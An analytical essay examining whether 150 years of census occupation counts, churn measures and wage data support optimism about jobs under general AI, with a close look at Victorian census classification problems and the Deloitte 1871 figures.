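# Do long-run job and wage records justify optimism about work under general AI?

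## The argument from past job counts to AI

People have worried for more than two centuries that machines will leave them without work. Krugman (2026), in *The Economics of Technological Change*, traces both the worry and the economic theory about it to the early Industrial Revolution. People most often reply by citing the job counts that governments have taken regularly since the nineteenth century, in which some occupations shrink almost to nothing while the total number of people at work rises.

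Many economists and journalists now give the same reply about artificial intelligence (AI). In April 2026 economists at Bank of America used it against what they called the "Armageddon narrative", as Lichtenberg reported in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (2026). In November the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), a commentary whose full title adds that technology makes lives better. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

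1. For about 150 years, occupations disappeared while total employment grew.
2. New occupations replaced the old ones.
3. Pay eventually rose with productivity.
4. AI is one more technology of this kind.

If all four hold, workers can expect AI to affect them roughly as the tractor and the computer did, with some losing their jobs and other, better-paid jobs appearing in time.

A person can accept one step of the argument and doubt the next. For instance, employment can hold up while pay collapses. Kishtainy recounts in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) that when machines took over weaving in mid-nineteenth-century Manchester, many hand-loom weavers, who would still have been counted as employed in a census, survived by working 18-hour days for less and less money.

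The claim about employment needs counts of workers, the claim about new occupations needs some way to tell when an occupation first appeared, and the claim about pay needs figures for wages, prices and output. The claim about AI needs evidence about what AI can do and a reason to think that whatever kept people in work before will still be there.

### Occupations, old and new

A census occupation table lists occupations and the number of people in each. In 1900, the table for a hypothetical small town has 400 farm labourers, 20 blacksmiths and 10 bakers. In 1950, it has 60 farm labourers, no blacksmiths, 15 bakers, and 500 people in garages, shops and offices. Most of the farm jobs have gone, but total employment has risen from 430 to 575. To follow such changes over many decades, economists first regroup the occupation codes of different censuses into one common list. This regrouping is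 called harmonisation, and the result is an occupational census series.

The usual real-world example is American farming, which employed roughly 40% of Americans in the early 1900s and employs about 1% now, according to Bank of America figures reported by Lichtenberg. The consultancy Deloitte compared employment over time across occupations in England and Wales, starting with the 1871 census.

Job tables count only the occupations they list. According to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), American statistical agencies did not recognise data scientists as an occupation until 2018, and by 2024 the country had 246,000 of them, with median pay of $113,000. The 2015 tables counted people doing that work under other occupations.

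Data scientists are also a typical example for people who say that new occupations replace old ones. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate, from work by Autor and others on job titles, that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had a speciality that did not exist in 1940. Bank of America built its case around this estimate. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, from September 2026, adds that more than six million Americans work in computer-related occupations that did not exist before computers. The magazine also estimates that AI itself has created around a million American jobs, compared with some 200,000 lay-offs that employers have attributed to it since mid-2023.

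Economists call it displacement when machines take over tasks that people did, and reinstatement when new tasks appear in which people find employment. Telephone operators are an example of both. Kishtainy lists them among the jobs that new technology created, and Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026) gives switchboard operators as its example of workers replaced outright.

Greg Ip, a Wall Street Journal columnist excerpted in The Dangerous Economist's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026), describes three ways technology leads to new jobs. It makes some of the workers who keep their jobs more productive and better paid. It gives rise to new businesses. It also makes some goods cheaper, which leaves consumers with more money to spend on other things that people must then make.

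The better pay in Ip's account depends on whether a machine replaces workers' skills or makes them more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a robot that installs electrical cable on building sites. Even if cheap installation made demand soar, nobody would need an electrician to do it, and the electrician's training in that task would lose its value. A laser level, by contrast, makes a builder's skill worth more, because it helps the builder frame a house more squarely than by eye but is no use to someone who cannot frame a house.

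Many tools fall between the robot and the laser level. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician finish sooner, but if the price of an installation falls by more than output rises, the electrician earns less. Acemoglu and colleagues count only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. Fibre-optic cabling is an example, because somebody had to learn to plan and maintain it.

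In a 2015 paper, Autor used cases like the laser level to explain why so many jobs remained after two centuries of automation. IWB Blog's *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026) summarises Autor's argument that tasks machines cannot do often become more valuable when machines do the tasks around them.

### Productivity, real wages and labour's share

The claim about pay needs three more definitions, and one example can illustrate them all. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, explains productivity with an imaginary bakery. Each day, a baker works eight hours, a sales assistant works seven, and together they make and sell 600 loaves. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, here 600 / 15, or 40 loaves an hour.

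A real wage is a money wage measured by what it will buy. The assistant earns £8 an hour and a loaf costs £1, so an hour's work buys eight loaves. If pay rose to £9 and the price of a loaf to £1.50, an hour's work would buy only six, so the real wage would have fallen even though the money wage had risen.

Measured real wages depend on which prices are used. The real consumption wage divides money wages by the cost of what workers buy, and the real product wage divides them by the price of what the economy produces. Suppose a bakery assistant's money wage and the price of bread stay the same while rent and coal prices double. Measured in bread, the assistant's wage is unchanged, but the household is a good deal poorer.

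Labour share is the fraction of income that goes to pay for work. The bakery sells its loaves for £600 a day and spends £300 on flour, electricity and other supplies, which leaves £300 of value added. Wages come to £152, so the labour share is about 51%. The other £148, the capital share, pays for the premises and the oven. Statisticians do the same calculation for whole economies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the American labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947.

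The ONS then adds a second shift, with another baker and another assistant, which doubles employment. The bakery now makes 1,200 loaves in 27 hours, so productivity rises 11%, from 40 loaves an hour to 44.4, but bakers still earn £12 an hour and assistants £8. Value added doubles to £600, wages come to £272, and the labour share drops to about 45%. After rent on the building and the oven, the bakery makes an extra £120 a day in profit.

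If pay follows productivity, that £120 will eventually reach workers. Rival bakeries might bid up bakers' wages, or they might cut the price of bread, which would raise everyone's real wage a little. This process has been slow before. Real wages in Britain hardly grew between about 1800 and 1840 while output per worker rose, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named Engels' pause.

### Some tasks, or all of them

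The last step of the argument places AI in a line of earlier inventions. Kishtainy does this with the idea of a general purpose technology, one that has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. His sequence starts with steam power, then electricity, then computing and communications, and he thinks AI is probably next. Technologies like these are the argument's reference class, the set of past cases from which forecasters draw a prediction.

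How natural it seems to extend past job counts to AI depends on the kind of AI. A job consists of many tasks. A lawyer drafts contracts but also meets clients and argues in court, so an AI that only drafts contracts leaves the lawyer with the rest of the job and more time to do it. Most forecasts about today's tools concern this kind of AI, which does some tasks in a great many jobs. According to Lichtenberg, Bank of America estimated that generative AI could affect about one job in four worldwide. Citing the International Labour Organization, the bank put 13% of jobs in the group where AI would help the worker and only 2.3% in the group that AI could automate. But it also raised the possibility of "AI as worker itself", in which AI agents carry out long chains of tasks by themselves.

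General AI is AI able to do most or all of the work people do, including work that does not exist yet. The definition includes future work because the argument relies on new occupations, which nobody can list in advance. Definitions differ mainly over whether the standard is "most" or "all" work. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) requires the ability to do every economically valuable task, and distinguishes such AI from any "normal technology" by its ability to substitute for human thinking, which earlier machines complemented.

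The most exact version is in Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, which starts from a list of every kind of work that produces anything of value. For any one kind of work, call it ω, the amount that gets done is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power that goes into the task, and α is the computing power it takes to match one unit of human work. If no computer can do the task at all, α is infinite. General AI has arrived, on Restrepo's definition, once α is a finite number for every kind of work on the list.

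The computing power a task needs may be finite but still enormous. A computer may be able to do a task, but at such expense that employers keep hiring people for it, and Restrepo strictly separates what AI could do from what would be worth paying for it to do. The tasks AI could do include physical work, since computers can control machines. They also include work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, because Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the missing human.

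Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that AI can replace people in every job. They argue that nobody would watch a computer play sport in place of an athlete, because audiences pay to see human struggle. They propose a looser test, under which general AI needs to cover only enough tasks for the economy to grow without limit on those alone. AI could then count as general even if people kept a few jobs permanently.

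### The Economist's version

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (14 May 2026) makes the historical case at length. It opens with figures for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, where a record share of working-age people had jobs and unemployment was just 5%. According to the article, economists reject the "lump of labour fallacy", the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. When technology pushes some people out of their occupations, it enriches others, who spend the gains on goods and services that employ somebody else.

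Agriculture's share of the English labour force has fallen since the sixteenth century without ever dropping suddenly, and in America the tractor took generations to shrink the farm workforce. During the Industrial Revolution, between 1760 and 1860, the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5m to 12m. In the middle of the twentieth century, the share of American employment moving between industries or occupations was at times more than double today's, and people remember those years for rising wages. The Economist attributes Engels' pause to war and grain tariffs, which made food expensive, rather than to machines.

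The Economist also argues from the speed of past change. It cites a 2012 paper by the economist Robert Gordon, who found that since 1300 income per person in the world's most advanced economy of the day had never grown by more than about 2.5% a year. Technology spread slowly, so jobs disappeared slowly, and new technologies have never put large numbers of people out of work for long. It would be unprecedented for AI to do so.

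The Economist concedes that advances in what AI can do could "render current data, and extrapolations from this, obsolete". *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), the leading article in the same issue, repeats that technological progress has never in modern times hurt the overall demand for human labour. But it allows that people could one day become uneconomical, as horses did in the age of the car, with most or all income going to the owners of capital. It considers that a long way off, if it ever happens.

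The Economist lists the signs that would change its view: American income per person growing faster than Gordon's 2.5% while real wages stay weak, a jump in corporate profits, and many industries shedding jobs at once. It expects any such break to come in a recession, because almost all of America's lost routine jobs disappeared in recessions.

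## What 150 years of occupational counts show

*Technology and people* (Stewart, De and Cole, 2015), a study by three Deloitte economists, uses occupational figures from the censuses of England and Wales between 1871, the first with detailed data, and 2011. There is no figure for 1941 because of the war. The economists added data from the Labour Force Survey, a British household survey, for 1992 to 2014. They merged official categories that had changed, but warn that changed definitions may still explain some of the movement between censuses.

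### England and Wales, 1871 to 2011

The broadest comparison is between "muscle power" and "caring" jobs. The muscle power group contains farm, construction and factory labourers, miners, cleaners and domestic servants. The caring group contains health, teaching, welfare and children's professionals and care home workers. Muscle power employed more than twenty times as many people as caring in 1871, but about two-thirds as many in 2011.

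| Group or occupation | Earlier census | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle power | 23.7% of employment (1871) | 8.3% |
| Caring | 1.1% of employment (1871) | 12.2% |
| Agricultural labourers | 6.6% of the workforce (1871) | 0.2% |
| Launderers | 200,000 people (1901) | 35,000 |
| Accountants | 9,832 people (1871) | 215,678 |
| Nurses | 28,000 people (1871) | almost 750,000 |
| Hairdressers and barbers | 1 for every 1,793 residents (1871) | 1 for every 287 |

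Stewart and colleagues explain these figures by four mechanisms. One is that machines replaced some workers outright, which raised productivity and lowered prices. The number of agricultural labourers fell by 95%, and plumbing, electricity and the washing machine similarly replaced workers in commercial laundries.

New technology also needs people to build and run it. The number of telephone and telegraph operators rose forty-fold between 1871 and 1971. In 1871 they were all telegraph operators, because the telephone had not yet been patented. Automatic switchboards, the internet and mobile phones then reduced their number.

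In medicine, accountancy and similar work, technology made workers more useful, and as customers grew richer they bought more of these services. This explains the growth in the number of accountants and part of the growth in the number of nurses. Finally, cheaper necessities left people with more money for other things. Food's share of the basket used for Britain's retail price index fell from 34.8% in 1950 to 11.4% in 2014. Between 1951 and 2011, the number of bar staff quadrupled, even though the traditional pub was in decline.

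The counts are good evidence that these occupations grew and shrank, but much weaker evidence of why. Some manufacturing jobs went to cheaper countries, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. State spending contributed a lot to the growth in caring jobs. It was less than 10% of national income in 1851, mostly for the armed forces, and has averaged 43% over the past half century. Much of the caring work also existed already. In 1871 domestic servants, relatives and nuns did most of the nursing, so the census either put them under "muscle power" or did not count them as workers. Laundry moved the other way, from paid work into the home, where no census counts it.

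### Churn in the United States

For the United States, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, wanted a single number for how much the whole mix of jobs changed in a decade. They call it churn. They sorted workers into 20 occupation groups, worked out each group's share of employment at the start and end of the decade, and added up the changes, ignoring whether each was a rise or a fall:

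$$\text{churn} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \left| s_i^{\text{end}} - s_i^{\text{start}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of employment in group $i$. Between 2012 and 2022, sales occupations fell from 10.8% of employment to 9.1%, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. The changes in the other 18 groups are added in the same way. Each net move between groups counts twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other, so a churn of 10 points means that a net 5% of employment has changed groups.

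The twenty occupational groups are coarse because detailed occupations cannot be matched over such a long span, as Deming explains in *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning. America had no software engineers in 1880 and has no canalmen or hucksters now.

Farming employed more than 40% of American workers in 1880 and about 3% in 1970. Its share fell steadily, by about four percentage points a decade on average, with a loss of nearly eight points from 1880 to 1900 and more than 13 from 1940 to 1970. Blue-collar work held at about 40% of employment until 1960, then fell to 20% by 2010. Professional jobs, which Deming and colleagues define to include managers, engineers, teachers and doctors, grew from under 10% in 1880 to about 45% in 2024.

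Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970. People were still leaving farm work, transport occupations fell from 15% of employment to 8% as Americans moved from the railway to the car, and construction, repair, clerical and professional work all grew quickly. Churn was lowest between 1990 and 2017, when personal computers and the internet spread, although many people expected it to be high. In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk from computers, and their paper has been cited many thousands of times.

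The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants faster innovation, had already found the same pattern over a longer period, 1850 to 2015, in *False Alarmism* (2017). Churn was above 50% of jobs per decade between 1850 and 1870, above 25% from 1920 to 1980, about 20% in the 1980s and 1990s, and 14% in the 2000s. It was 6% in the half-decade from 2010 to 2015. Much of the early churn came from settlers taking up farms in the West, which had little to do with machines replacing workers.

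ITIF also estimated how many jobs technology directly created and eliminated, judging occupation by occupation, and admits that these judgements are open to error. By its estimates, technology directly eliminated more jobs than it created in every decade since 1850. The ratio of created to eliminated jobs was highest in the 1950s, at 83 to 100.

ITIF, which is firmly on the optimists' side, argues that jobs making and tending new machines never replaced the jobs that the machines took, because a firm would have no reason to buy a machine that needed as much labour to build as it saved. It says the replacement jobs come from the extra spending that higher productivity makes possible. In the 1960s janitors, freight handlers, house cleaners and secretaries accounted for 56% of all net job creation. The argument seems right to me as an account of the 1960s, but it applies to general AI only if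 the extra spending still goes on human work.

### Faster change since 2019

Occupational churn was lower between 2010 and 2019 than in almost any decade since the 1880s. When Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and a second survey that ran to 2024 gave a slightly higher figure. Part of the increase comes from measuring longer periods, since occupations' shares of employment have more time to drift in twelve or fourteen years than in ten, but a few extra years at the old pace would hardly have raised churn this much.

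Retail accounts for part of the jump. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of American employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs while the economy added more than 19 million. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025), Deming calls the pandemic "an accelerant" for a move to online shopping that was coming anyway. Online retailers used AI to predict what customers would buy, but chatbots cannot explain churn up to 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022.

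Researchers working with the Budget Lab at Yale tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the early years of computers and of the internet, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

More recent figures show sharper changes in some parts of the labour market. In the labour economist Gad Levanon's analysis of American occupational statistics for 2025, clerical and sales jobs fell steeply while much professional and managerial work grew faster than before. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use payroll records up to June 2026 and find no displacement across the economy as a whole. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of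 their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap narrows once they allow for education, and some of the divergence started before generative AI, so they present it as an early indicator and make no claim about cause.

Optimists can reasonably reply to figures like these that job statistics pick up losses sooner than gains. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the computer era. Between 1982 and 1998, newly founded American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms on balance lost almost a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs. Anyone who looked only at established employers in the early 1980s would have seen the decline but missed most of the jobs replacing those lost.

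Their data for the AI period, which run to the first quarter of 2026, show no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and its job gains or losses. They point out that either slow adoption or AI having no effect on employment would produce this result.

### What shares leave out

Churn measures changes in occupations' shares of employment, so it can miss an overall loss of jobs, which matters a great deal for AI. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, 50 in offices and 50 in factories. Ten years later it has 90 jobs, 45 in each. Both shares are still 50%, so churn is zero even though ten people are out of work.

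Deming and colleagues used shares because the size and make-up of the labour force changed so much over 140 years, which is sensible for comparing the 1890s with the 1990s. Churn therefore measures how unevenly change falls across occupations. Past technologies had very uneven effects. The tractor, for example, reduced farm jobs but not clerical ones. An AI that could do most kinds of work might reduce employment in every occupational group at a similar rate, and churn could then stay low even as total employment fell.

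A falling share of employment can also hide growth in the number of workers. According to ITIF, farming's share of American employment fell between 1880 and 1900, but the number of people working in farming rose by 14%, because the rest of the workforce grew faster. The population grew from 23 million in 1850 to 76 million in 1900, and with that many new customers an occupation could lose share for decades without employing fewer people.

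ITIF also counts absolute losses, which avoids both problems. It puts them at almost 9% of jobs in the 1940s, the worst decade, and 1.8% from 2010 to 2015. This measure still compares only the start and end of each period, so it misses jobs that disappear in a recession and return before the next count. It also does not follow the people who held the lost jobs.

Unemployment figures capture some of what occupational counts miss, but they conflict for the AI period. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI. Workers in these occupations take longer to find new jobs but are not losing jobs any faster. An analysis by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among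 the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed, which points to a generally weaker job market. Both findings are compatible with an occupational mix that appears stable.

### Population, employment rates and hours

Stewart and colleagues conclude that employment in the UK "has more than doubled" in a century and a half, but so has the population. The census counted about 22.7 million people in England and Wales in 1871 and 56.1 million in 2011, an increase of nearly 150%. Employment had to grow by the same percentage to keep the same share of people in work, so a mere doubling would have lowered that share.

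So "more than doubled" is roughly what one would expect if the share of people with jobs had stayed about the same. This still supports the optimists, and I think it is a better argument than the headline. Most of the occupations that employed people in 1871 shrank or changed beyond recognition, yet the number of people in work grew to two and a half times what it was.

The employment rate, the share of people above a certain age who have a job, adjusts for population growth. In the United States it was about 56% in 1964, the year President Johnson created a national commission on automation, which later recommended a guaranteed minimum income. The rate rose above 64% in 2000 and was about 60% in 2024.

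This total combines two opposite trends, because women entered paid work in large numbers while men's participation fell. Some of the rise also comes from paid workers taking over work, such as child care, that people used to do unpaid at home. The number of American child-care workers rose from one million in 1990 to almost two million in 2010, and ITIF attributes part of that increase to changing attitudes about both parents having jobs.

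An employment rate treats a person who works 20 hours a week and a person who works 60 as the same. The amount of paid work in an economy is really a product of three numbers:

$$\text{total hours} = \text{population} \times \text{employment rate} \times \text{hours per worker}$$

Hours per worker have fallen considerably. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that in 1870 a full-time worker worked about 2,750 hours a year in Britain and about 3,100 in the United States. By 2000 the average worker in either country, part-timers included, worked fewer than 1,900. If British employment roughly kept pace with population, paid work per resident has dropped by about a third since the first census in the Deloitte series. The American decline has continued more slowly since 2000. According to Deming and colleagues, the population has grown by about 20% and total hours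 by about 16%, so hours per resident are down by about 3%.

These figures could mean that machines are slowly reducing the need for human labour, or that workers are taking part of their gains as free time. Some evidence suggests that people choose to work less when they have more money. Esposito and Zhang cite studies of lottery winners, whose earnings from work fall by about ten cents in Sweden and about fifty cents in the United States for each extra dollar of unearned income. But a shorter working year is a gain only for people whose hourly pay has risen enough for them to afford it.

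### Pay, and the work behind the title

Job counts don't measure pay, so an impoverished Manchester hand-loom weaver adds as much to the total as a prosperous accountant. The number of care workers and home carers in Britain rose by 168% between 1992 and 2014, and that figure would be the same whether their wages had doubled or halved.

The American census data include wages only from 1940 onwards, so they cannot show whether farm workers earned more or less than people in growing occupations between 1880 and 1940. Stewart and colleagues cite falling prices for goods such as food and televisions to argue that workers gained as consumers, but they give no wage series.

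Ranking occupations by pay makes the job counts slightly more informative. Deming and colleagues sorted American jobs by average wage and found that low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about two percentage points of employment share between 2016 and 2022, while high-paid ones gained slightly more than four. Employment therefore shifted towards better-paid occupations, but the calculation would give the same result if pay within those occupations had been falling.

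The counts also don't show how the work changes within an occupation that keeps its title. Britain had 123,000 typists and related keyboard workers in 1992 and 53,000 in 2014, but far more people were typing by then. Summers told the Harvard Gazette that the same happened in America, where few people once used keyboards and now everybody does, though fewer are employed only to use them. Such changes can happen quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) compares the 2018 and 2022 editions of O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. It finds that 46% of the occupations that could be matched had changed at least some of their tasks but kept the same title and code.

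## How changes in classification affect the counts

An occupation can shrink in census tables just because clerks have changed how they classify people. *The Classification of Occupations in the 1881 Census of England and Wales* (Woollard, 1999) gives the example of carters. In 1861 clerks counted all carters as road carriers, but in 1881 they counted only town carters that way and put rural ones under agricultural labourers. The tables would therefore show carriers declining and farm workers increasing, even though the carters were doing the same work.

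British census officials knew about the problem. Their report on the 1881 census, reprinted on the history website Vision of Britain as *Occupations*, called occupations "perhaps the least satisfactory part of the Census". Stewart and colleagues quote this complaint in their Deloitte study but date it to 1871, when the officials thought householders had answered the question better than ever before. The report on the 1891 census, also on Vision of Britain, repeats the complaint and blames mainly the "extremely inaccurate and inadequate manner" in which people described their work.

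### From the household form to the printed table

In the last week of March 1881, about 35,000 census enumerators left a form at every household, on which the householder wrote each person's "rank, profession or occupation". The enumerators collected the forms on 4 or 5 April, filled in those that families had been unable to complete, and had six days to copy everything into a book. They corrected entries that looked wrong to them and used many abbreviations, some of them unclear. "C.M.", for example, could mean a coal miner or someone in cotton manufacturing. Local registrars then checked the books, and one in Sheffield seems to have changed a man's occupation from "Humbug" to "Angel or Bishop of the Catholic and Apostolic Church".

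In London, clerks sorted the population of just under 26 million into 414 headings by making ticks on large sheets. People had described themselves in about 1.5 million ways, and the clerks' dictionary listed about 8,000. The office paid the clerks by the tick. Each month it had other clerks redo a sample of each clerk's work, and it docked his pay if he had made too many mistakes.

Many census entries could be classified in more than one way. A "clothier" usually made cloth in Yorkshire but sold clothes elsewhere. In Leicestershire, most of the men who fitted kitchen ranges were counted under iron and steel, but at least one was counted under house fittings. William Ogle, who was in charge of the statistics in 1881, later warned that even a heading that never changed could cover different people at different censuses, because a new set of temporary clerks settled the doubtful cases each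 time. He expected the mistakes to cancel out in large occupations and in national totals, but not in small occupations.

Woollard tested this by comparing the printed table for the Isle of Man, which had about 53,500 people, with a recoding of the original 1881 entries. A project at the University of Essex did the recoding in the 1990s, partly by machine. About 450 database searches picked out titles containing words such as "baker", but a search could put a "Bricklayer and Baker" with the bakers instead of the bricklayers, so the team coded most of the 1.3 million titles by hand.

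The population shares of the 24 broad orders in the printed table and the recoded data all matched to within one percentage point, but single headings could differ greatly. The printed table has 208 gardeners in private households and 7 working elsewhere, while the recoded data have 32 and 189. The clerks who made the printed table could see the whole household, whereas the recoders saw only the job title. Even so, the printed figure could easily be the worse one, because only two of the 183 people listed simply as "gardener" appear in the books as servants of the household they lived in.

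Because most people had no occupation, one percentage point of the population is a larger share of people with occupations. Among people with occupations, agriculture's share is 16.7% in the printed table and 18.2% in the recoded data. That 1.5-point gap, from coding alone, is nearly as large as the 1.7 points that American sales occupations lost between 2012 and 2022. Modern statistical offices code more consistently, but the gap is a reason not to read much into small movements in old data.

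### Wives, the retired and labourers

The rules about who counted as a worker changed too. In 1871 the census office put 4.27 million women who kept house, nearly all of them wives, in the same "domestic class" as servants. Its report, Vision of Britain's *Occupations of the People*, explains that wives did the same kind of work as servants but without direct payment. The 1881 census had no heading for these women, and clerks put them with the unoccupied. Comparing the class totals without adjusting for this change would show a false drop of four million workers.

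The 1871 census total for women in agriculture adds up only if it includes most of the 92,187 daughters and other female relatives who lived in farmhouses. In 1881 the clerks had instructions to count a farmer's grown-up sons as agricultural but not to tally his daughters at all. This change removed tens of thousands of women from the agricultural count.

In 1871 the office also counted retired people, prisoners and asylum patients under their former occupations, and did not try to separate people who were out of work. In 1881 it moved most retired people to the unoccupied group, but still counted workhouse inmates and prisoners under their old trades.

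Labourers were the hardest to classify, because a farm labourer could easily write only "labourer". Between 1861 and 1871 the number of men who called themselves agricultural labourers fell by about 150,000, while the number who called themselves just labourers rose by about 203,000. On these figures alone, the whole decline could be due to men leaving out the word "agricultural". The census office suspected this and printed the two sets of figures side by side.

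But the office also had farmers' reports of how many labourers they employed. In 17 English counties, that number fell 28%, from 281,634 in 1851 to 201,903 in 1871. These reports came from different people answering a different question, and a farmer had no reason to omit that his labourers worked on a farm. The office concluded that many labourers really had moved to other work, and this seems right.

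There is no such cross-check for women's work, which the historian Edward Higgs argues the Victorian censuses under-recorded. One reason is that the office wanted each person's main occupation on census day, in early April, so a woman who worked in the fields only at harvest could easily appear only as a wife. Another is that in 1881 the office told its clerks to strike out a married woman's domestic occupation, such as housekeeper, if her husband worked in some other trade.

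There were mistakes in the other direction as well. In the Isle of Man, the recoders put eight people with titles like "Help at Home" under domestic service. Seven were daughters of the head of the household and the eighth was a sister.

These changes make trends in women's employment particularly hard to interpret. The number of women aged 15 and over with a specific occupation rose by 30% between 1851 and 1871, and the census office thought women were moving quickly into paid work. But the office had expanded its instructions to enumerators in 1861 and again in 1871, so some of the rise may be due to better recording.

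### How many nurses were there in 1871?

In the Deloitte study, the number of nurses grows 26-fold from 28,000 in 1871, but Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the 1871 figure leaves out most of the people who did the nursing.

The 28,000 figure includes only the 28,417 nurses whom the census office listed as "not domestic servants". The same report lists another 75,491 nurses among the servants. If they all count, there were about 104,000 nurses in 1871 and the number has grown roughly sevenfold.

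Counting all the servant nurses as sick-nurses is probably wrong too. Their most common age was 15 to 20, compared with 55 to 65 for the other nurses, which suggests that many of the servants were nursemaids looking after children. The job title often doesn't show which kind of nurse someone was. In the recoded Isle of Man data, 63 people are under the heading that includes sick-nurses. The books list 23 of them as servants in the household where they lived, and 17 of those 23 had given their occupation only as "Nurse".

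The comparison also has to account for population growth. England and Wales had one nurse for every 800 residents in 1871 and one for every 75 in 2011, roughly a tenfold increase per head. If the servant nurses are included, the 1871 figure is one for every 220, and the increase is about threefold.

These figures leave out people who nursed their own relatives. If the 4.27 million women keeping house spent a twentieth of their working time on sick family members, that would equal the work of 214,000 full-time nurses, more than seven times the official number. Including them would bring the 1871 ratio to about one nurse for every 94 residents. This modest assumption would remove most of the growth, though the twentieth is a guess and a fair comparison would also have to add the time families spent nursing relatives in 2011.

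Some of the growth is certainly new work, such as running a dialysis machine, which no nurse did in 1871. Some is old work that has been reclassified, since a servant who sat with an invalid used to be counted as a servant. Some is old work that became paid when the state took over care that daughters used to provide unpaid, especially after the National Health Service was created in 1948.

Optimists can fairly count newly paid work as employment, since the jobs and wages are real. But it is weak evidence that technology creates new things for people to do, and it depends on someone, in this case mostly taxpayers, being willing to pay for it.

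### Who was in the 1871 workforce?

Shares of employment need a total to divide by, and the 1871 total in the Deloitte study looks too large. Stewart and colleagues show just under a million agricultural labourers in 1871 and put them at 6.6% of the workforce. That implies a workforce of more than 14 million. The class totals in the 1871 report on Vision of Britain give a much smaller number:

| Group in the 1871 census | People |
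|---|---|
| Professional | 684,102 |
| Domestic service, inns and lodgings | 1,633,514 |
| Commercial | 815,424 |
| Agricultural | 1,657,138 |
| Industrial | 5,137,725 |
| General labourers and vague descriptions | 802,303 |
| **All with an occupation** | **10,730,206** |
| Wives and others keeping house | 4,271,657 |
| **All, including those keeping house** | **15,001,863** |

The other 7.7 million people were children without an occupation and people living on their property.

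The simplest explanation is that the Deloitte total includes the women keeping house. Farm labourers of both sexes, with shepherds and live-in farm servants, numbered about 980,000. That is 6.5% of the 15.0 million total that includes these women, close to the published 6.6%, but 9.1% of the 10.7 million total that excludes them.

The study's "muscle power" group supports the same conclusion. The study puts this group at 23.7% of employment in 1871, but domestic servants, farm labourers, general labourers and miners alone were about 30% of people with an occupation, before adding factory hands. They fit within that share only if the total is nearer 15 million.

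Historians' figures agree with the smaller total of 10.7 million people with occupations. The whole agricultural class, including farmers, was 15.4% of that total and would be 11% of 15.0 million. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole put farming, forestry and fishing at about 15% of the occupied population of Great Britain in 1871.

The error, if it is one, understates Deloitte's case. With the smaller total, muscle power falls from about 33% of employment to 8.3%, rather than from 23.7%. The caring group starts at about 1.5% rather than 1.1%, or about 2.2% if it includes all the servant nurses, and reaches 12.2% in 2011. So the broad shift from muscle to care is real, even though the nursing figure is uncertain.

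The choice of total for 1871 matters more for the claim that employment kept up with population. The UK had 30.5 million people in work in 2014, and England and Wales, with about nine-tenths of the population, would have had some 27 million of them. That is 2.5 times the 10.7 million of 1871, and the population also grew about 2.5 times. Measured from the 1871 total of 15.0 million, which includes people who kept house, employment grew only 1.8 times, and work would seem to have become much scarcer. The 10.7 million is the right starting point because the modern figure also leaves out people who keep house. The unpaid labour that machines such as the washing machine saved at home therefore never appears as lost jobs in this comparison.

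### Joining up the American codes

American researchers have a big advantage because they can use samples of individual census records as well as the printed totals, but they still have to deal with changing lists of occupation codes. Deming and colleagues joined three lists, one based on the 1950 census that covers 1880 to 1950, one that covers 1950 to 2000, and one they built themselves for 2000 to 2022. They linked the lists by matching old codes to new ones in the years where two lists meet.

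Each link between an old classification and a new one loses detail. If workers with one old code end up under several new ones, the researcher has to use a broader group that contains them all, or assign them all to one new code and accept some error. After two such links the result is rough, and Deming and colleagues could follow only about 20 groups all the way from 1880.

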